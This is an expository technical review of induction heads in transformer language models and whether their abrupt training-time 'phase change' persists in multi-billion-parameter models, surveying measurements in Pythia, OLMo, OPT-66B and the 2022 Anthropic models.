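# Persistence of the induction-head phase change in multi-billion-parameter language models

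## Induction heads, the in-context learning score and the bump in the loss

Induction heads are small components of transformer language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. When part of a text recurs, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict whatever followed it last time. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, first described these heads in models with only two layers. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then reported that they form abruptly, early in training, just as the model becomes much better at using the earlier part of a text and its training curve shows a visible kink. The paper calls the whole event a "phase change". The most detailed observations of it come from very small models, and there is less evidence for the models people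 actually use, which have billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets).

### Tokens, loss, heads and checkpoints

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that does come next. The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it, measured in nats. The loss is 0.69 nats for a probability of one half and 2.3 nats for a probability of one tenth. Reducing the loss by one nat multiplies the probability of the correct token by about 2.7. A training curve plots the average loss over many tokens.

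Each position in the text has a vector, a long list of numbers that starts out encoding the token at that position. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. A layer usually consists of an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately, and attention heads, which carry information from one position to another. At each position, a head divides a total weight of one among that position and the earlier ones, and fetches a mixture of their contents in those proportions. Elhage and colleagues stressed that separate sets of parameters determine where a head attends and what it carries over from there. The first set does this by comparing a "query" computed at the current position with a "key" computed at each candidate position.

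A checkpoint is a copy of a model's parameters saved at one point in training. To find out when a head acquired its function, researchers run the same test on successive checkpoints, so the spacing of the checkpoints limits how precisely they can date the change.

### How two heads complete "The Dursleys"

Olsson and colleagues often used the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* as an example because it repeats the name Dursley. Their models split "The Dursleys" into the four tokens "The", "D", "urs" and "leys". Suppose the text has reached "The D urs" for the second time. In their account, completing the phrase takes two heads in different layers.

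The first is a previous-token head, in an earlier layer. At every position it attends to the previous token and writes information about that token into the current vector. At the first "leys", it adds the information that the previous token was "urs", so the vector there encodes both tokens.

The induction head is in a later layer. Its query, at the second "urs", encodes the current token. Its keys use what the previous-token head wrote to encode which token came before each position. The query matches the key at the first "leys", so most of the head's attention goes there. The head then copies "leys" by raising its probability as the next token.

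This procedure does not depend on the name Dursley. The rule is usually written [A][B] … [A] → [B], and it works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in the training data. This distinguishes induction from a memorised table of which words tend to follow which.

In a comment published with the 2022 paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a test of how well this account fits real models. His group trained two-layer models without MLPs and replaced the heads' attention patterns with idealised ones. An exact "attend one step back" pattern recovered 99% of the loss difference that the previous-token head accounts for. For the induction head, a simple rule (attend to the first token and to exact matches) recovered about 65%, and adding matches on the two preceding tokens recovered another 10%. That leaves about a quarter of the induction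 head's effect unexplained, even in these small models. Olsson and colleagues also saw evidence of a different version of the circuit in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In that version, the earlier head fetches the *position* of the previous "urs" and the induction head attends one step further on.

### Why one layer cannot do it

In a one-layer model, all the heads work in parallel on vectors that encode only their own token and perhaps its position. The vector at "leys" therefore contains no information about the "urs" before it. A head at the second "urs" can find the first, but it would retrieve only "urs", which doesn't help predict what comes next. Elhage and colleagues showed that one-layer models without MLPs instead combine bigrams (which token tends to follow the current one) with "skip-trigrams", fixed associations in which a token somewhere earlier in the text changes the odds of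 what follows the current one. During training, the model has to store each of those associations separately in its parameters.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that a one-layer transformer can solve the task on inputs of *n* tokens only if the product *hmp* grows at least in proportion to *n*, where *h* is the number of heads, *m* is the length of the vectors and *p* is the number of bits of precision. A two-layer transformer can solve the task with a fixed *h*, a fixed *m* and a precision that grows with the logarithm of *n*.

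The proof borrows a puzzle from communication theory. Alice has a string of *k* bits, and Bob has the number of one position in it. Alice sends Bob a single message, and Bob must then name the bit at his position. She does not know which bit he needs, so her message must be at least *k* bits long. The proof turns this puzzle into a text by placing a "?" before the bit Bob needs, a 0 before each of the others, and a final "?" at the end. Any model that performs induction will answer the final "?" with the bit Bob needs. A single attention head computes a weighted average over positions, and Alice can total the contribution of her own positions without knowing Bob's markers. She sends him those totals, which take a number of bits proportional to *hmp*, and Bob finishes the calculation. A one-layer model that solved the task with a small *hmp* would therefore let them solve the puzzle with a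 message shorter than *k* bits, which is impossible.

This result describes how the required model size grows with context length, and its implications for small models are easy to overstate. The small models that Olsson and colleagues trained had 12 heads per layer, vectors of length 768 and a context of 8,192 tokens. Twelve times 768 is 9,216, which exceeds the context length even before multiplying by the bits of precision, so the bound does not rule out induction in a one-layer model of that size. The main evidence against it is the simpler mechanical argument, along with experiments by Bietti and others, cited by Sanford and colleagues, that trained two-layer models on the task but had trouble doing so with one layer.

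### The prefix-matching score

To find induction heads among the many heads of a model, researchers feed it nonsense. They draw a random sequence of *L* tokens, repeat it, and measure how much attention each head pays to the position that induction would pick out. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, give the formula in its clearest form. With α(*i*, *j*) for the attention that a head at position *i* pays to position *j*,

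$$\text{prefix-matching score} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=L+1}^{2L} \alpha\,(i,\; i-L+1)$$

The sum runs over the second copy. Position *i* − *L* holds the same token in the first copy, and *i* − *L* + 1 is the position after that. For example, with *L* = 4 and the sequence k q b t k q b t, the second q is at position 6, and the formula uses the attention from there to position 3, which holds b, the token that followed q last time. A perfect induction head scores 1, while a head that spread its attention evenly over everything so far would score about 0.014 with *L* = 50, the value Aoyama and colleagues normally used.

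The tokens must be random. In ordinary prose, a head might attend to "leys" because it is a plausible next token, without any matching, and random tokens rule out that explanation.

The prefix-matching score covers only half of the definition of an induction head. The head must also copy, meaning that its output raises the probability of the token it attends to, which Olsson and colleagues tested separately. The distinction matters because they found a few heads in their larger models that match prefixes well but lower the probability of the matched token.

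### The in-context learning score

"In-context learning" has two meanings in this literature. Many people use it for the ability to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, which made OpenAI's GPT-3 famous. Olsson and colleagues used a broader meaning from earlier work on scaling, which is that the loss falls as the model gets further into a text because it has more preceding text to use. Their in-context learning score is the average loss at the 500th token of a context minus the average loss at the 50th.

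Suppose a model has an average loss of 3.0 nats at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th. Its score is 2.6 − 3.0 = −0.4. A more negative score means a larger benefit from context. From here on, we report gains as positive numbers, so this model gains 0.4 nats. The geometric average of the probability it gives the right token is about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50.

Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that token positions 50 and 500 are somewhat arbitrary choices, so they also looked at how the loss falls across all positions. Before the phase change, the loss largely stops falling at around the 50th token. Afterwards it keeps falling well past that point, so the result does not depend on the two positions chosen.

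However, the score is a difference between two losses, so it does not change if a model improves by the same amount at both positions. A model can therefore still learn a great deal late in training, including about how to use context, while its score stays flat.

### What happened in the small models

For their 2022 study, Olsson and colleagues trained twelve small transformers with one to six layers, half of them with MLPs and half without. They trained each model on about 10 billion tokens and saved 200 checkpoints, one for about every 50 million tokens. At each checkpoint they measured the model's loss, its in-context learning score and the prefix-matching score of every head.

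In every model with at least two layers, three changes happened within the same narrow window of training. The gain from context jumped from below 0.15 nats to roughly 0.4 and stayed there, the first heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared, and the loss curve showed a bump. A training curve normally falls steeply at first and then more and more gently. At the bump, the loss keeps falling, but the curve steepens again for a while before it resumes flattening. Olsson and colleagues found no other stretch of training where the curve bent that way. The one-layer models showed no bump, no induction heads and no large gain from context.

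Olsson and colleagues put the change at about 1 to 3 billion tokens when describing the small models, but at 2.5 to 5 billion in their main argument, which concerns models of all sizes. Checkpoints are 50 million tokens apart, so a window of two billion tokens contains around 40 of them, enough to make it impressive that the three changes coincide.

The training schedule alone cannot have caused the change. The learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) was still increasing over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the start of the earlier window, but the one-layer models had the same increase and did not show the change. A second set of small models, trained only on books, also went through the change. The study is still limited because it had only one training run per model, and models trained on the same dataset saw the same text in the same order.

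### Which tokens get better and which get worse

An average can change for many reasons, so Olsson and colleagues also compared the losses on individual tokens at the start and end of the window. In the *Harry Potter* paragraph, the losses change mostly on repeated text. The loss on "leys" in a later "The Dursleys" drops sharply, as expected from an induction circuit.

The model gets worse at predicting other tokens, and these are stronger evidence of what changed. The paragraph uses "Mrs" twice, each time followed by "Dursley", before it mentions "Mrs Potter". After the change, the model puts too much probability on "D" after the third "Mrs", and its loss on "Potter" goes up. A rule that repeats what followed "Mrs" last time would produce this mistake, but a general improvement in the model's grasp of English would not.

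Olsson and colleagues pointed out that one paragraph from one novel is only an anecdote, and they also ran a broader check using the losses on 10,000 tokens, each from a different text. They treated each checkpoint's losses as a point in a space of 10,000 dimensions and projected the points onto the two directions in which they varied most. The projected points form a path through training for each model, and this path turns abruptly during the window for every model with more than one layer. This shows that the change in predictions is widespread, but not that induction accounts for all of it.

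### Three things called "the phase change"

Olsson and colleagues used "phase change" for the whole cluster of events, which made sense for models in which the events happened together. Aoyama and colleagues instead apply "phase change" and "phase transition" to the formation of the heads, which they date from the point where the prefix-matching curve starts to climb. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use "phase transition" for any qualitative shift in behaviour or internal structure. They warn that behaviour and internal structure need not shift at the same time or equally abruptly.

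It is better to name three phenomena separately, because detecting each one requires different data. The *induction bump* is a feature of the average loss, so anyone with a sufficiently detailed training log can look for it. The *jump in the score* is a change in how much the model benefits from context, and measuring it requires the loss at different positions, at several checkpoints. The *formation of the heads* is a change inside the model, and observing it requires the model's parameters. A developer might publish the training log without the other data, or the reverse. Finding induction heads in a finished model, for instance, does not show whether its loss curve ever had a bump.

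Closely related measurements can change at slightly different times. Aoyama and colleagues followed a model with 125 million parameters and found that its accuracy at completing repeated random sequences rose slightly later than its prefix-matching score. This happened because accuracy counts a prediction only when the model ranks the right token first, so the right token can rise from last to second place in a vocabulary of 50,257 without changing the accuracy.

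In a simple setting, induction heads and the loss are very closely linked. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces a minimal transformer, trained on an artificial task, to 19 effective parameters. Three of these make up an induction head, and their growth drives the drop in the loss. When only those three are trained, the head still emerges, slightly sooner. But an induction head solves that task, whereas many other skills also lower the loss on ordinary text, and many other things may be changing in a large model during the same period of training.

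Does the phase change persist in models with many billions of parameters, and is it the only sharp change that does? The answers matter to anyone who hopes to catch sudden new abilities by testing a model at intervals during training, because if an ability appears between two tests, the first test gives no warning of it.

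## What has been measured in models from one billion parameters upward

In their 2022 paper, Olsson and colleagues measured the bump, the jump in the score and the formation of the induction heads in a model with 13 billion parameters, the largest in which anyone has measured them directly. Later researchers have mostly looked at the heads alone, usually in models of one to three billion parameters. All the evidence from models above 13 billion parameters is indirect.

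### Six models from 13 million to 13 billion parameters

Besides their twelve small models, Olsson and colleagues studied six "full-scale" models from Anthropic, the AI company where they worked. These have 4, 6, 10, 16, 24 and 40 layers and 13 million, 42 million, 200 million, 810 million, 2.7 billion and 13 billion parameters, respectively, not counting the parameters that convert tokens into vectors. The smallest has 32 attention heads and the largest has 1,600.

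Olsson and colleagues took the same measurements at each checkpoint as in the small models, and reported the same change in all six full-scale models. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the gain from context rises from below 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and the induction heads and the bump appear. For the large models, this window comes about 1 to 2% of the way through training.

In the small models, induction heads form in the last layer or the one before it, but in the 24- and 40-layer models most of them form in the first half of the network. This leaves many later layers to process what the induction heads retrieve. The full-scale models also have more heads with prefix-matching scores between those of obvious induction heads and those of other heads.

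Olsson and colleagues also compared how much the loss falls with each doubling of the training text. It falls more in large models than in small ones until about the time of the phase change, and more in the small ones afterwards. The large models therefore seem to pass some kind of turning point along with the small ones, although we can't tell from this pattern whether induction heads are responsible.

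The most direct test would be ablation, which means switching off heads one at a time and measuring the effect on the model. Olsson and colleagues did this only in the small models because of the compute required. A larger model has more heads to test and each test takes longer, so they estimated that the total compute grows as the 1.33 power of the number of parameters. Going from 13 million to 13 billion parameters would multiply it by about 10,000. They described their evidence for large models as mainly correlational and only "medium" in strength.

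As with the small models, each size had one training run, and every run used the same text in the same order. The similar timing is therefore weaker evidence than six independent results would be, because an oddity in the text around the three-billionth token would have affected all of them. Results from the models trained only on books make this explanation less likely, but those models were all small.

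### At most one checkpoint inside the window

The small models had 200 evenly spaced checkpoints. The full-scale models had 14 or 15, saved at steps 32, 64, 128 and so on, doubling up to 131,072, with one or two more at the end. A step is one adjustment of the parameters. At step 2,048, every model had been trained on 2.15 billion tokens, or about 1.05 million per step.

At that rate, the next two checkpoints come at 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens. But the 2.7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models began using more tokens per step sometime after step 2,048, so their next checkpoint came at 4.3 billion tokens or later. If the number of tokens per step had doubled right after that step, the checkpoint would have come at 6.4 billion.

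The window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens contains at most one checkpoint of each large model, compared with about 50 for a small one. The window's start falls between two checkpoints of the large models, so it cannot have been measured in them.

Nobody knows how quickly the 13-billion-parameter model changed. If its gain from context rose by 0.25 nats between two checkpoints, the measurements would be the same whether the rise happened within 100 million tokens or steadily over two billion.

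Most of the gain arrived within one or two doublings of the training text, and it changed little afterwards. An even rise over the twelve doublings between step 32 and step 131,072 would have added about 0.03 nats per doubling. The checkpoints therefore rule out a slow rise over the whole of training, and "abrupt" is a fair description when training is measured in doublings of the text.

The evidence for the bump is weaker. Detecting that a curve has become steeper takes at least three points, because it requires comparing two slopes. Around the change, the 13-billion-parameter model has three checkpoints, at 1.07 billion tokens, 2.15 billion, and 4.3 billion or later. These are enough to detect a large bump but not to show its width or shape, and they could miss a small one.

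The small models help to interpret these sparse curves. The largest of them has six layers, 12 heads per layer and vectors of length 768, the same dimensions as one of the full-scale models. The two differ in some details, such as the training data and the use of some heads that can look back only a limited distance. But the small model's 200 checkpoints plainly show a fast change, and it is reasonable to guess that the change was equally fast in the full-scale model, which has only 15 checkpoints. Extending the guess to 13 billion parameters is riskier, because a coarse curve looks much the same for any change that fits between two checkpoints.

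### Pythia, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters

Pythia is a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, with 154 public checkpoints for each size. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, used Pythia to follow circuits through training. They define a circuit as a small part of the network that can do a task nearly as well as the whole model. They searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

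Two of the four tasks rely on induction heads. In one, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". In the other, it reads that a war lasted "from 1732 to 17" and should complete the year with a number above 32.

At each checkpoint, Tigges and colleagues scored the heads in the circuit for induction behaviour and added up the scores. In most of the models they examined this way, which go up to 2.8 billion parameters, the total starts to rise sharply soon after 2 billion tokens. Immediately afterward, the models become able to complete the year. This is good independent support for the timing in the 2022 paper, because a different group trained these models on different data.

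The total includes only heads that are already part of the circuit, and Tigges and colleagues warned that circuits from early checkpoints, where the model still does badly at the task, are generally not meaningful. An induction head could therefore form a little before it appears in their curves.

To save computation, the Pythia models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters were measured only on performance, and their circuits were not analysed. On the year task, these models learned at about the same rate as all the others above 160 million parameters. On the task with John and Mary, they learned more slowly than the models from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at roughly the pace of the 160-million-parameter model. Their induction heads probably form on a similar schedule, but this is inferred from behaviour.

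Pythia has 154 checkpoints and the full-scale models of 2022 have 14, but the spacing near the phase change is almost the same in both. Pythia's checkpoints are at steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then at every thousandth step. Each step uses 2.1 million tokens, so the checkpoints near the change come at 1.07, 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 billion tokens. Nearly all of the extra checkpoints come later in training.

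### Three models with about one billion active parameters

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, examined the attention heads of Pythia 1B and of OLMo 1B and OLMoE, two models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). OLMo 1B is an ordinary transformer. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that has 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion of them for each token. Xu tested each model at eight to ten checkpoints.

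The test resembles the prefix-matching score. Each of the 2,000 test texts contains random filler, then a random pair A B, then more filler and a final A. For each head, Xu divided the attention from the final A to B by the attention to a typical other position. Xu called this ratio selectivity and counted a head as an induction head if its selectivity reached 50. This threshold is fairly lenient, because in a text of 256 tokens a head can reach it with less than a fifth of its attention on B.

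Xu finds that at least three heads qualify as induction heads at about 6 billion tokens in Pythia 1B, 23 billion in OLMo 1B and 20 billion in OLMoE. These numbers depend heavily on which checkpoints Xu tested, which may explain some of the large apparent delay in the two Ai2 models, OLMo 1B and OLMoE.

Xu's main series of Pythia 1B checkpoints skips from 1.07 to 6.3 billion tokens, and between those two checkpoints the selectivity of the head that ends up strongest rises from 3.9 to 172. In a separate check of how much selectivity can arise by chance, Xu tested the checkpoint at 2.1 billion tokens, where the best head scores 125. Pythia 1B therefore had at least one strong induction head by 2.1 billion tokens, a third of the headline figure of 6.3 billion, which agrees well with the results of Tigges and colleagues.

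The same check suggests that other heads took longer. At 2.1 billion tokens, 20 heads were more selective than chance would normally produce, and by 10.5 billion there were 33. Dating the change by the first strong head therefore gives an earlier answer than waiting for the number of heads to level off.

Xu also looked for an earlier sign that a head is about to specialise. For each head, Xu collected its outputs on all 2,000 texts and calculated a "participation ratio", which roughly counts how many independent directions the outputs vary in:

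$$\text{PR} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

Here the σ's are the singular values of the table of outputs, which measure how strongly the outputs vary in each direction. If the outputs varied equally in ten directions and in no others, the ratio would be 10. For the strongest induction head in Pythia 1B, the ratio rises from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion training tokens, while the head's selectivity is still negligible.

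Xu described this as a twelvefold lead, since the head first passes the selectivity threshold at 6.3 billion tokens. But if the reading of 125 at 2.1 billion tokens belongs to the same head, the lead is at most fourfold. Even the shorter lead suggests that something was happening in this head before it began to do induction.

Neither OLMo 1B nor OLMoE provides good evidence that induction appears late. Xu's first three checkpoints for OLMo 1B are at 2, 10 and 23 billion tokens, and the paper is inconsistent about when induction first appears. In one table, one of the three final induction heads already passes the test at 2 billion tokens, but according to the text, induction first appears at about 10 billion. The earliest public checkpoint for OLMoE, at 20 billion tokens, already contains at least five induction heads, so the change could have happened at any time before then.

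Xu did not measure the in-context learning score or look for a bump, and each of the three models was trained only once. The paper also incorrectly describes the 2022 study as covering models of up to about 100 million parameters, when the largest model in that study was more than 100 times that size.

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) reports another sudden rise, in an ordinarily trained model with 128 heads, the same number as Pythia 1B. Twelve of its heads reach prefix-matching scores above 0.8. Many heads' scores peak suddenly early in training and then decline.

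### Models with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, tracked both the induction heads and the in-context learning score during training. They mainly studied two unusual ways of building a deep network. A "depth-grown" model starts with four layers and repeatedly duplicates some of them until it reaches full depth. A "looped" model runs the same block of layers more than once. They compared both with an ordinary model at three sizes, the largest with 3 billion parameters and 36 layers.

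Kapl and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and mostly saved checkpoints every 2,000 steps, or 4.7 billion tokens. The first checkpoint after the start of training therefore comes near the end of the window that Olsson and colleagues reported for the phase change. Kapl and colleagues acknowledged that this spacing is too wide to resolve the earliest transition in the induction heads. The spacing for the 1.7-billion-parameter models is only slightly narrower, at 4.2 billion tokens.

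After that, the in-context learning score gradually falls in all their models. Predictions improve throughout the text, but more near the beginning. The score stayed flat in the 2022 study, and this difference matters for interpreting what the score measures. These results can't show whether the score jumps, because the series starts too late to include a reading from before any jump.

The depth-grown model gives a better idea of when its induction heads formed. Kapl and colleagues trained the four-layer stage for 2,000 warm-up steps plus one forty-fifth of the next 34,040 steps, so the first duplication came at about step 2,756, or 6.5 billion tokens. By then, two heads in the third layer had high prefix-matching scores. They traced the finished model's twelve strongest induction heads back through the duplications and found that ten descend from those two.

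This result is weak evidence about large models. The finished network has 3 billion parameters, but most of its best induction heads started out in a network with a ninth of its depth. The early duplications also lowered the prefix-matching scores, which recovered quickly with further training. The study had only one training run for each type of language model, so we can't tell how much of this would happen in another run.

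The table shows how few readings there are near the change in models with at least one billion parameters.

| Model | Followed during training | Nearest checkpoints, in billions of tokens | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B (Xu) | Attention of each head | 1.07, 2.1 (side test only), 6.3 | Bump, score |
| OLMo 1B (Xu) | Attention of each head | 2, 10, 23 | Bump, score |
| OLMoE, 1B active of 7B (Xu) | Attention of each head | 20, 41 | Bump, score, everything before 20 |
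| Pythia, up to 2.8B (Tigges and colleagues) | Induction heads within task circuits | 1.07, 2.1, 4.2, 6.3 | Bump, score |
| Three types of 1.7B model (Kapl and colleagues) | Prefix matching, score | 4.2, 8.4 | Bump, readings before the change |
| Full-scale 2.7B (Olsson and colleagues) | Loss, score, heads | 1.07, 2.15, then 4.3 or later | Ablations |
| Three types of 3B model (Kapl and colleagues) | Prefix matching, score | 4.7, 9.4 | Bump, readings before the change |
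| Pythia 6.9B and 12B (Tigges and colleagues) | Performance on tasks | 1.07, 2.1, 4.2, 6.3 | Bump, score, heads |
| Full-scale 13B (Olsson and colleagues) | Loss, score, heads | 1.07, 2.15, then 4.3 or later | Ablations |

Several groups have found evidence that the heads form early, at least in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. The evidence for the jump in the score and the bump is weaker, because only the two full-scale models in the table have scores from before and after the change, and both come from the same study. An independent check at up to 12 billion parameters would only require measuring the loss at the 50th and 500th tokens in Pythia's public checkpoints, which include several from the first few billion tokens of training.

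### Finished models above 13 billion parameters

In a comment published with the 2022 paper, Tom Lieberum applied the paper's definition of induction heads to finished public models. He found likely induction heads in GPT2-XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-Neo-2.7B. They mostly began to appear around the middle of the network.

*Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known test above 13 billion parameters. The team studied OPT-66B, Meta's open 66-billion-parameter model, and found a small set of heads that scored highly on both prefix matching and copying. These heads overlapped with those that mattered most when the model learned tasks from examples in its prompt. The team also removed about 70% of the model's attention heads with little loss of performance on those tasks.

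At least one model five times as large as the 13-billion-parameter model has induction heads, and they seem to be useful. That counts against the idea that very large models learn some better method instead.

The OPT-66B test was run on a finished model, so it provides almost no evidence about a phase change. The model would look the same at the end of training whether its induction heads had formed within 100 million tokens or within 100 billion.

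### The missing start of OLMo 2 32B

OLMo 2 32B seems the most promising open model for studying the transition itself above 13 billion parameters. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes the OLMo 2 family and the release of its data, training logs and thousands of checkpoints. Each checkpoint's name gives its step number and the number of tokens the model had been trained on, as Ai2's *OLMo 2 0325 32B* explains.

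A user's question, *Clarification on `rope_theta` in the checkpoints*, mentions a checkpoint from step 1,000 whose label, "9B", gives the approximate number of tokens read. Walsh and colleagues used 2,048 sequences of 4,096 tokens at each step, or 8.4 million tokens, so the model had read 8.4 billion tokens by step 1,000. If that is the earliest public checkpoint after the start, and the change happens between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens as in the 2022 models, then no public checkpoint was saved during the change.

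Checkpoints tend to miss the phase change more often in larger models because these models train on more tokens per step. A window of 2.5 billion tokens lasts about 2,400 steps at the batch size Olsson and colleagues started with, 1,200 in Pythia, 600 in OLMo 2 7B and only 300 in OLMo 2 32B. If checkpoints are saved every 1,000 steps, at least two will fall within the 2,400-step window, but probably none will fall within the 300-step window.

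A common interval between saved checkpoints is a thousand training steps. *OLMo* (2024), the paper on Ai2's first OLMo models, describes more than 500 checkpoints at that interval. This spacing is sensible for a long training run, but it leaves almost no checkpoints in the first few billion tokens.

The timing of the change in OLMo 2 32B may not depend only on the number of tokens. Aoyama and colleagues found that batch size, the amount of text per step, helps to predict when induction heads form. At step 1,000, OLMo 2 32B has read four times as much text as Pythia 1B had at the same step, but its parameters have been adjusted the same number of times. It is also only halfway through its warm-up, the first 2,000 steps, during which the size of the adjustments increases from zero.

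If the phase change depends more on the number of weight updates than on the number of tokens, it might not have happened by that point. A prefix-matching test on this checkpoint would largely settle whether it had. If the test found no induction heads, the later public checkpoints could show them forming. Otherwise, their formation could not be observed unless earlier checkpoints became available.

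### What the training logs could add

Training logs avoid some of these problems because they don't require storing a copy of the model. If the log of OLMo 2 32B recorded the loss at every step, it would have about 300 readings between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, compared with at most one for the full-scale models of 2022. Walsh and colleagues link to public logs for the OLMo 2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. Apparently no one has published a search for the induction bump in them.

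The usual plots of these logs make a bump early in training hard to see. *OLMoE* (2024), for example, plots the model's losses over its whole training run of about 5 trillion tokens. On a linear axis, the first 5 billion tokens take up a thousandth of the width, or 0.2 millimetres on a plot 20 centimetres wide. Anyone looking for a bump would have to zoom in on the beginning of the raw data.

An early drop in the loss of OLMo 2 32B could have a cause other than the formation of induction heads. The model's learning-rate warm-up lasts for 16.8 billion tokens, far beyond the window in which the phase change occurred in earlier models. Weight updates get larger during warm-up, which may itself make the loss fall faster. OLMo 2 32B also has no one-layer counterpart to serve as a control, as the small models of 2022 did.

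The training data could also affect the bump. To prevent sudden spikes in the loss, Walsh and colleagues removed documents with long runs of repeated phrases, which are the documents where an induction head would help most. Without those documents, forming induction heads might lower the average loss by less, and the bump could be harder to see even if the heads formed just as quickly.

### Denser early checkpoints

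Ai2 has since released *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, a set of checkpoints from a repeat of the early part of the OLMo 2 1B run, saved every 1,000 steps from step 0. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, used 37 of these checkpoints, covering about 76 billion tokens, to study how the model comes to represent moral language.

That study shows how much happens in this period, though it didn't test for induction heads. By step 4,000, a simple classifier reading the model's internal vectors could tell morally loaded sentences from neutral ones with about 95% accuracy. Even these checkpoints are rather far apart for tracking induction. They come every 2.1 billion tokens, so there is again just one between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens.

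OLMo 2 7B seems to have the best coverage. In *Stage clarifications*, a question about the names of the model's checkpoints on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Neelectric listed several from very early steps, including 150, 600, 700, 850, 900 and 2,000. The labels give only rounded token counts, but the model used 4.2 million tokens per step, so these steps correspond to about 0.6, 2.5, 2.9, 3.6, 3.8 and 8.4 billion tokens.

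Four of these checkpoints fall inside the 2022 window, more than for any model in the table. They lack the label that normally marks the main stage of pretraining, and Neelectric could only guess that they belong to it. If so, anyone can download checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model from before, during and after the period when its induction heads should form. These checkpoints appear to have no published prefix-matching or in-context learning scores yet.

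## The view that induction is a special case

Perhaps the phase change persists in large models and is the only sharp change that does. Training would then be gradual apart from one early event, which stands out because induction needs several parts to work together and is useful almost everywhere in text. Olsson and colleagues did not claim this, and noted that other abilities, such as adding multi-digit numbers, sometimes appear abruptly too, but their loss curves are the best evidence for the view.

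### The only bend in the loss curve

The loss curves of Olsson and colleagues steepen again, and so stop being convex, only at the induction bump. In the small models, this is also where the loss first departs from that of a one-layer model.

They argued that a change must affect many tokens to be visible on the loss curve, because the loss is an average over many thousands of tokens. Suppose a model suddenly learns addition, and its loss on the digits of sums falls by 2 nats. If one token in 100,000 is such a digit, the average loss falls by only 0.00002 nats. By comparison, the gain from context grew by about 0.25 nats during the induction change.

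The loss of finished models also falls along smooth curves, known as scaling laws, as developers add parameters, data or computing power. One-layer transformers are a known exception. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that they follow a different law from deeper ones. Olsson and colleagues thought it plausible that one-layer models differ because they lack induction heads. If they are right, induction has a large enough effect to change the scaling laws.

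The claim that this is "the only place" has weaker support for large models than for small ones. The small models' curves cover 10 billion tokens in fine detail and show only one other slight irregularity, at about 5 billion tokens, which Olsson and colleagues traced to a change they had made in a training setting. The full-scale models trained for much longer, but the gaps between their checkpoints kept doubling. The four smallest have no checkpoint between about 34 and 69 billion tokens, so a second bump lasting 5 billion tokens could have occurred in that gap without appearing in the measured curve.

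### Why a circuit with several parts forms suddenly

A previous-token head is of little use if no later head reads its output, and an induction head has nothing to match until the previous-token head works. Training therefore does little to improve either one while the other is missing. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* by intervening in the network during training.

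The experiments used images instead of text. Each sequence contains two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the two characters again. The model has to give the label that followed it the first time. The labels are random in every sequence, so memorising them doesn't help.

A two-layer transformer without MLPs first learned to guess between the two labels in the sequence, which gives 50% accuracy and a loss of 0.69 nats. The loss stayed there for some time, then dropped almost to zero as induction heads formed, and accuracy reached 99.99%.

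To show how a plateau like this can arise, Singh and colleagues analysed a toy problem in which training has to find three vectors, **a**, **b** and **c**, but the loss depends only on their product:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j,k}\left(a_i^{\text{true}}\, b_j^{\text{true}}\, c_k^{\text{true}} - a_i b_j c_k\right)^2$$

The effect is easiest to see if each vector is a single number whose correct value is 1. The loss is then ½(1 − *abc*)², and training changes *a* at the rate

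$$\frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1 - abc)$$

When *b* and *c* are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, so *a* improves about a hundredth as fast as it would if *b* and *c* were already correct. The same is true of *b* and *c*. All three start slowly, and each one speeds up the other two as it grows.

If all three start at 0.1, the loss takes about 8.1 units of time to fall from 0.50 to 0.38, and only another 1.4 units to fall to 0.04. If *b* and *c* are fixed at 1 from the start, the plateau disappears, and the loss falls fastest at the beginning and flattens out exponentially.

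Singh and colleagues applied the same test to a version of the real network with a single induction head. They held some of its computations at their ideal values throughout training, a method they called clamping, and let the rest learn. If the loss still plateaus and then drops suddenly, the computations left to learn must include at least two parts that depend on each other.

| Clamped throughout training | What the loss does while the rest learns |
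|---|---|
| Nothing | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token head | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 steps |
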